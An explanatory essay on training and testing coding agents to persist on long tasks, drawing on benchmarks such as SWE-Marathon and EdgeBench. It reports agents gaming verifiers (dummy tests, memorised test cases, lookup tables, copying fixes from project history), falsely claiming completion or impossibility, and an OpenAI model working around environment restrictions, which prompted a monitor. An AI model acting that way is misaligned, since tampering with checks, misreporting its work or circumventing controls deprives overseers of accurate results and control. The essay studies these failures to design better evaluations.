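| Tests the agent can run | Tests that decide the reward | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | The same tests | Stop when they pass |
| Some of them | Stricter hidden tests | Look for faults that the visible tests miss |
| None | Hidden tests | Write checks from the instruction |

The middle arrangement works only if the hidden tests are stricter than the visible ones. If the two sets closely resemble each other, passing the visible tests again becomes a good reason to stop. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* describes a version that adds checks for shortcuts. The agent can run public tests as it works, but a solution passes only if it gets full marks on the hidden tests and passes the shortcut checks. These reject programs that replay the public tests'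 outputs or ignore their input, so they would probably catch a lookup table like the one Codex wrote.

In CodeMidas, Ye and colleagues remove the project's own tests of the missing feature and keep the verifier outside the container until the attempt is over, so the agent has to work out from the task statement what to check. During training, the average number of different checks it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. This figure excludes any check that led to another edit, so it leaves out much of the checking that improved the code.

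The habit carried over unevenly to other tasks. Checks after the last edit rose from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench, but only from 0.93 to 0.99 on ProgramBench, where the model's score improved the most. No comparison model was trained with visible tests, so the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from hiding the tests.

Agents already check their work often without such training. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten models in the Terminus 2 harness. The harness's basic instructions don't tell models to test a finished solution, but the models almost always did, for example by running the program or inspecting a file. Declaring the work complete didn't count as a check. Teaching agents what to check is probably harder than teaching them to check at all. An agent that reruns six visible tests still doesn't know whether it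 has met the four requirements without tests.

A developer can find out how well an agent checks its own work by changing how much help it gets. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) compares three settings for writing the software that runs inside devices:

- The agent submits once, without the supplied tools for checking its work and without any feedback from the hidden tests.
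- The agent can build, run and test its program as often as it likes, but learns nothing about the hidden tests.
- The agent also gets detailed results from the hidden tests after it submits, and can then try again.

If an agent does better in the second setting than in the first, it can use its own checks. If it succeeds only in the third, it can fix faults that are pointed out to it but may not be able to find them itself. Training in the third setting would be risky. If the agent can submit without penalty and get back a list of faults, it can use submission as another test and may never learn to judge for itself whether the work is ready.

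### Rules for ending an attempt

The risk of losing everything by continuing, r, depends on the rules for ending an attempt. If r were 30 percent in the earlier example, another hour of checking would be worth only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, less than the 0.6 from submitting immediately. A strict time limit can therefore teach an agent to submit work that it has good reason to doubt.

One solution is to grade whatever is in the workspace when time runs out. In the ten-requirement example, the agent could then build the six tested requirements first and spend the remaining time on the other four. As long as the extra work didn't break anything, the agent would pass about 80 percent of the time whether or not it finished those four, so training would no longer favour skipping them. But the agent would get little practice deciding when it has finished, because it could always work until the limit. If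 the verifier also gave partial credit, a short limit could still teach the agent to do only the first part of the job, as in the paper-replication example.

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a score of zero to an agent that runs out of turns, tokens or time before it submits. In their main runs, a malformed tool call, an inexact submission command or a truncated response scores −1. They don't apply this penalty to running out of turns, because the agent made a real attempt and a harsher score would discourage exploration. But in their evaluations, the tests run whether or not the agent submits, so the benchmark scores don't measure how well it has learned to decide when it is done.

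Prime-RL and slime, two public training frameworks, have looser rules. If they can't find a usable tool call in the agent's response, they end the attempt and grade the project as it stands. An agent could therefore earn full reward for an attempt that ends in a garbled command, and training would reinforce that command along with the good work before it.

A model can also start submitting less often during training. In a run with the public framework SkyRL, the share of attempts that ended in a submission dropped from 96 to 61 percent. Average reward fell to 36 percent at the same time, then recovered within two updates.

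When a length penalty also applies to failed attempts, an agent loses less by failing early than by failing late. If the penalty is 0.2 times the share of the turn limit that the agent uses, failing after 2 of 100 turns lowers the score by 0.004, and failing after all 100 lowers it by 0.2. The −1 score for invalid attempts partly fixes this, because an agent can no longer keep its penalty small by producing a broken response on its second turn. An agent that submits a valid but useless answer on that turn still loses only 0.004.

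This may have contributed to the collapse that Liu, Wang and colleagues saw when they penalised reading and turns, although the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. That run averaged 45.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified over ten checkpoints, compared with 51.9 percent for the same recipe without a penalty.

### When the answer is within reach

An agent that can find an existing fix can pass the tests without writing one. In the Arctic-SWE run where the model came to search the Git history in almost every attempt, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that searching added 0.30 to the average reward. At first only a few attempts in a group find the fix this way, but they pass more often than the others, so each update makes searching more common. The model gets less and less practice at reading the code, locating the fault and testing a repair.

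Reinforcement learning can evidently make cheating routine in a model that rarely cheated before training. In a separate evaluation with history and internet access, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a model of the same size, with 9 billion parameters, was much less likely to take such shortcuts than one with 27 billion.

Agents can also learn to cheat through imitation. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which cheating in 1 percent of the imitation examples led to severe cheating during later reinforcement learning. A developer who filters a teacher's attempts only by test results could easily let that much cheating through.

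Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite a Cursor audit of 731 agent attempts, which found that 63 percent of one leading model's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. Blocking access to the project history and the internet lowered that model's score from 87.1 to 73.0 percent and that of Cursor's own model from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. A developer can correct an inflated benchmark score by closing the shortcuts and rerunning the evaluation, but has to retrain the model if the shortcuts were open during training.

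The incentive to search may be even stronger on longer tasks, because a successful search replaces hours of work and avoids the risk of running out of time.

### What tests rarely measure

An agent can meet every tested requirement honestly and still write code that nobody wants to maintain. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

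The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose work the maintainers accept 34 percent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

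Some rejections were about style or project conventions, which tests seldom cover. Others were for code that broke something else or didn't resolve the issue, so the tests had missed ordinary faults too. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests in the pull requests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one try, while a human contributor can usually respond to a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

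The human-written changes in that sample averaged about 17 lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks whose changes averaged more than 500 lines. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Those that passed the tests still had problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality. They needed an estimated 26 minutes of a person's time on average, and at least 15 minutes each. Passing tests may therefore be weaker evidence that the work is finished on larger tasks, but METR used only one model, did the reviewing itself and cautions that the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

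Neither study shows that training on tests makes code worse. METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Models can therefore improve in ways that these tests don't measure, perhaps because developers also use other rewards. If passing tests is the only reward, though, an agent isn't rewarded for making its code easier for others to maintain.

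A task builder could give maintainability some weight, without asking a judge to rate it, by releasing the task in stages. The agent would then have to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements. If it had written a database as a set of disconnected features, it would find the next stage harder to finish in time.

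## Judging whether the agent learned to persist

As with the Beihang group's student model, a model may score higher after training because it gives up less often or because it writes better code, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. If the developer also changed the harness, that change may explain the improvement. Longer attempts don't prove that the model learned to persist either, because a model that has become slower or more repetitive also takes more turns.

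### Higher scores without more persistence

In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The agents' attempts averaged between 9 and 30 minutes. The group then gave two of the agents extra help, without training any model. In one setting, the agent received test results after each round and could continue, for three rounds in total. In another, a person supplied a plan containing no code, and the agent made a single attempt.

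| Setting | GPT-5.3-Codex: tasks passed (%) | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: tasks passed (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.0 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| At least one pass in three separate attempts | 20.0 | – | 25.0 | – |
| Three rounds with test results | 40.0 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 43.8 |
| One attempt with a plan | 41.7 | 10.7 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

Agents scored much higher over three rounds with feedback than in three separate attempts, so they had evidently submitted work they could still improve. But the plan helped just as much, and Claude Opus 4.6 took less time with it than alone. A model that learned to write such plans could roughly triple its score without working any longer.

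The harness can matter more than the training. In the ProgramGym experiment, forcing extra rounds of review helped the untrained model more than training did.

### A test of persistence

A fair test gives the model the same long tasks before and after training, with the same harness, time limit and token budget. The tasks should come from projects that weren't used in training. The agent must be free to submit from the first turn, and the harness must not restart it when it stops. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the agent persists on its own.

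Each attempt then goes into one of six groups:

- **Success:** the end state passes the hidden tests.
- **Early stop:** the agent ends the attempt without claiming to have finished, for example by asking whether it should go on.
- **False claim of completion:** the agent says the work is done, but the hidden tests fail.
- **False claim of impossibility:** the agent says nobody could do the task, although a reference solution exists.
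- **Useless continuation:** the agent works until the limit but achieves nothing new in the last third of the attempt.
- **Out of time:** the agent reaches the limit while still making progress.

The developer can separate the last two groups by saving a copy of the workspace every half hour and running the hidden tests on each copy later, without showing the agent the results.

These counts still don't show whether an agent that quit could have finished. To find out, the developer can restore each abandoned attempt where it ended, tell the agent only to continue, and let it use the rest of its budget. If the agent then succeeds, it had stopped too early. The developer should also resume some successful attempts as a control, because extra work can do damage. In *LongCLI-Bench*, two of the models broke existing features on one more task after the third round than after the second.

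The numbers below are invented. A developer trains the same starting model in two ways, producing models A and B. Each model makes four attempts at each of 50 tasks.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Early stop | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| False claim of completion | 70 | 40 | 62 |
| False claim of impossibility | 20 | 8 | 18 |
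| Useless continuation | 15 | 52 | 12 |
| Out of time | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Quit, but succeeded when resumed | 36 | 6 | 40 |

Both trained models would score 30 percent on a benchmark, up from 20. Model B has become more able but hardly more persistent. It still quits in 108 attempts, compared with 120 before training, and it could have finished 40 of those 108.

Model A quits in only 58 attempts and could have finished 6 of them, so it has learned to persist. Compared with model B, it has 62 fewer attempts that end in quitting but only 20 more successes. It also has 37 more attempts that continue uselessly and 5 more that run out of time. If an attempt costs hundreds of dollars, the developer might reasonably prefer model B and have the harness send it back to work when it stops.

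RepoFactory and CodeMidas both raised benchmark scores, but scores alone can't show whether their models resemble A or B. At $300 per attempt, the full test would cost $120,000 for 200 attempts before training and 200 after, not counting the resumed ones. Even with that many attempts, the rise from 20 to 30 percent would have a standard error of about 4 points if all the attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the developer should compare the models task by task.

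### How attempts fail in SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon, the benchmark that includes the blog port, provides some evidence about how attempts at long tasks end. In eight of its 20 tasks, the agent must copy or port existing software, such as Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. In another five, it must build a working clone of a product such as Slack. Five more involve machine learning, and two are optimisation problems. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours depending on the task. Each combination attempted every task five times, making 1,300 attempts in total.

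Three of the product clones have to pass both the hidden software tests and a browser test, in which an agent tries to use the product as a customer would. The lower of the two scores counts. One Slack clone had a working server but failed because new users couldn't get past the registration window.

No combination succeeded in more than 30 percent of its attempts. In a talk based on a slightly larger set of 1,400 attempts, Desai and colleagues reported success rates of 26 percent for the best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and 12 percent for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

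To find out why attempts failed, the group had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failures from ten of the tasks, none of them product clones. It set aside 141 in which the software crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 with too little evidence. The other 526 had these causes:

| Cause | Share (%) | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or incomplete code | 41.6 | 219 |
| Timeout | 31.4 | 165 |
| Reward hacking | 15.4 | 81 |
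| Premature termination | 7.6 | 40 |
| Inadequate checking of its own work | 4.0 | 21 |

Premature termination accounts for only about one failure in thirteen by this count. The true share may be higher, because the labelling rules that could hide early stopping in the blog port apply to all ten tasks. The category also combines early submissions with refusals to attempt the task, so there is no separate count of false claims of impossibility. No person or second model checked the labels, and GPT-5.5 judged some of its own attempts.

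The labels are hard to interpret in some cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was writing a C compiler in Rust and submitted its work as final with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. GPT-5.5 labelled this premature termination because the agent knew about the two failures. But the agent was near its time limit and may not have been able to fix them in the minutes left.

In another attempt, the same model extended an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Its own checks passed 34,212 times without a failure, and it submitted with confidence. The official tests also included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected, and the model's checks had missed those errors. Its claim of completion was false, though apparently honest. GPT-5.5 found a weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of the 526 failures in the sample.

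Timeouts are ambiguous too. GLM 5.1 spent its full three-hour limit working on a Java language server, a program that helps code editors analyze Java code. It passed 42.8 percent of the main tests, and several functions were barely implemented. The final score doesn't show whether the agent was still improving or had been stuck for an hour.

Repeated tool calls can be a sign that an agent is continuing without making progress. In Claude Code, attempts with the shortest runs of identical tool calls passed 41.9 percent of the time, while those with the longest runs passed 3.2 percent. The pass rate also fell steadily as runs got longer in two of the other four main harnesses. An agent may repeat itself because the task is too hard for it, so the repetition didn't necessarily cause the failure. Still, the pattern suggests that many long attempts contain little useful work, which fits the earlier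 finding that attempts using the most tokens passed slightly less often than those using the fewest.

Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they read 50 failed attempts by hand. In one common failure, the agent made a superficial change, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until it reached its step limit. Those agents didn't quit, but they needed to drop a plan that wasn't working.

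### Cheating as a way of giving up

An agent can also abandon a task by trying to fool the verifier. In SWE-Marathon, 13.8 percent of attempts included at least one step towards cheating. 132 submissions clearly tried to bypass the verifier, and none of them earned any reward. Most came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did this in 26.0 percent and 22.0 percent of their attempts, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

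In one attempt at the Kubernetes port, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly concluded after about 25 steps that it couldn't do the job honestly. The verifier required at least 3,000 tests to pass, so the agent arranged for 3,005 dummy tests to appear when scoring began. Desai and colleagues had built checks for test tampering, and the attempt scored zero.

Cheating can also follow long and honest work. After about 1,500 steps on the WebAssembly task, Gemini 3.5 Flash made its program recognise the invalid examples in the visible tests instead of checking validity. The verifier rebuilt those tests from the official specification at scoring time, so the memorised answers didn't match.

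Attempts to cheat used 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. If the verifier had accepted them, training would have favoured these shorter attempts over hours of honest work. A test of persistence should therefore count cheating separately, even when the cheat passes the hidden tests, so that a model that has learned to cheat isn't mistaken for one that has learned to finish the task.

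### Progress over twelve hours in EdgeBench

SWE-Marathon gives each attempt one final score. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how scores change over at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, large software projects, mathematical proofs and games, and human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each. The agent can submit its work many times, and a judge in a separate container returns a score or a description of the faults. The harness also scores the workspace at regular intervals without telling the agent.

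The group, from the Chinese company ByteDance, ran five models three times on each task. The average score at time t closely follows this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score so far, S_max is the level that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that level, and β sets how steeply it rises. A rough fit to Claude Opus 4.8's published averages is S_max = 54.5, t_mid = 0.8 hours and β = 1:

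| Hours | Published score | Score from the rough fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 38.9 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| 24 | – | 52.7 |

On this curve, the first two hours add about 39 points and the second twelve hours add less than 2. The same type of curve also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour averages to within about a point.

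The smooth curve appears only in averages over many tasks, while scores on single tasks often stay flat for hours and then jump. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the particular formula isn't special. The measure also records only the best score so far, so an agent that ruins its work after six hours shows no decline. It can also reward luck. In an early version of a task based on the game NetHack, an agent removed the fixed random seed and made 311 submissions, with a best score of 1,501 and an average of 484.

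The *EdgeBench* harness resumes the run when an agent tries to stop early. The curves therefore show what agents can achieve when the harness keeps them working, not whether they would have continued on their own. The benchmark also doesn't compare models before and after training on long tasks.

There is good evidence that continuing can be worthwhile. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run could build on earlier work and on the judge's feedback. It scored higher even though many submissions brought no improvement. In a task on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Together, those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. A developer counting how often an agent continues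 uselessly therefore shouldn't conclude from a few failed tries that it is stuck.

*EdgeBench* also shows that models can improve their scores faster without submitting more often. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as many points in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, which came out seven months earlier. The number of submissions showed no clear trend across the models tested, but a larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the score. This looks like better judgement about what to try next, which someone who sees only the benchmark score could easily mistake for persistence.

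Zhu and colleagues also tried to keep agents going on 14 tasks by using Codex's built-in goal mode or a "Ralph loop", which repeatedly sends the agent back to the same task. Goal mode raised GPT-5.4's average from 26.1 to 31.8 points, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. The loop added 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.5. Results on single tasks varied widely. On one task, GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 with neither method, 54.2 in goal mode and zero with the loop. With so few tasks, even the 5.7-point gain is uncertain, but the possibility that the harness affects scores is another reason to keep it fixed when testing the effect of training.

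### When stopping is right

An agent should give up on an impossible task and explain why. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether agents cheat in this situation. It changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so one that passes has ignored them or tampered with the tests.

A developer could build training tasks on the same principle, in pairs. In one version of a task, the instruction requires a function to return dates from oldest to newest, and the tests check for that order. In the other, the instruction is the same, but a visible test requires the reverse order. The right response to the second version is to stop and report the conflict. Because the solvable version looks almost the same, the agent can't learn to give up on every task of that kind.

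Rewarding an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible can teach it to quit. Suppose that 10 percent of the training tasks are impossible and that the agent completes the others 5 percent of the time. If a completed task and a correct report of impossibility each earn 1, and a false report carries no penalty, an agent that immediately declares every task impossible earns an average of 0.10, while one that always attempts the task earns 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.045.

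Subtracting 1 for a false report lowers the average score of the agent that always quits to 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The penalty can also give GRPO something to learn from when no attempt succeeds. If three of four attempts at a solvable task score 0 and the fourth scores −1 for calling it impossible, the false report has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have +0.58 each.

But those three attempts get the same positive advantage whether the agent worked until the limit or falsely claimed to have finished. A penalty that applies only to claims of impossibility could therefore teach the agent to say "done" instead of "impossible". The developer could prevent this by applying the same penalty to false claims of completion, so that the agent loses less reward by admitting its work is unfinished than by hiding it.

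The verifier should also require evidence when an agent reports that a task is impossible. If the builder planted a contradiction, the verifier can check whether the report names the instruction and the test that conflict. Tasks that are impossible for other reasons, such as a missing password or an offline service, need similar evidence. Reports about tasks that nobody has solved are much harder to judge, because the builder doesn't know the right answer.

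### Persistence past a boundary

Sometimes an agent can reach the end state only by breaking a rule. In that case it should stop or ask for permission.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model it had trained for long-running work and was using internally. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction in their environment. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed this behaviour.

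The company paused access to the model and used the incidents to build new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training the model to remember instructions helped it follow them for longer. Forgetting may therefore explain some of the unwanted behaviour, but not all of it, because in at least one case the model wrote that it was getting around a control.

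OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole attempt, since a series of steps can break a rule even when each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no rates to compare with other models.

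A test of persistence can give the agent a clear restriction that blocks the easiest route to the end state. Some tasks should leave a permitted route, and others should leave none. An agent that breaks the restriction fails even if all the hidden tests pass. If no permitted route exists, the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the restriction.
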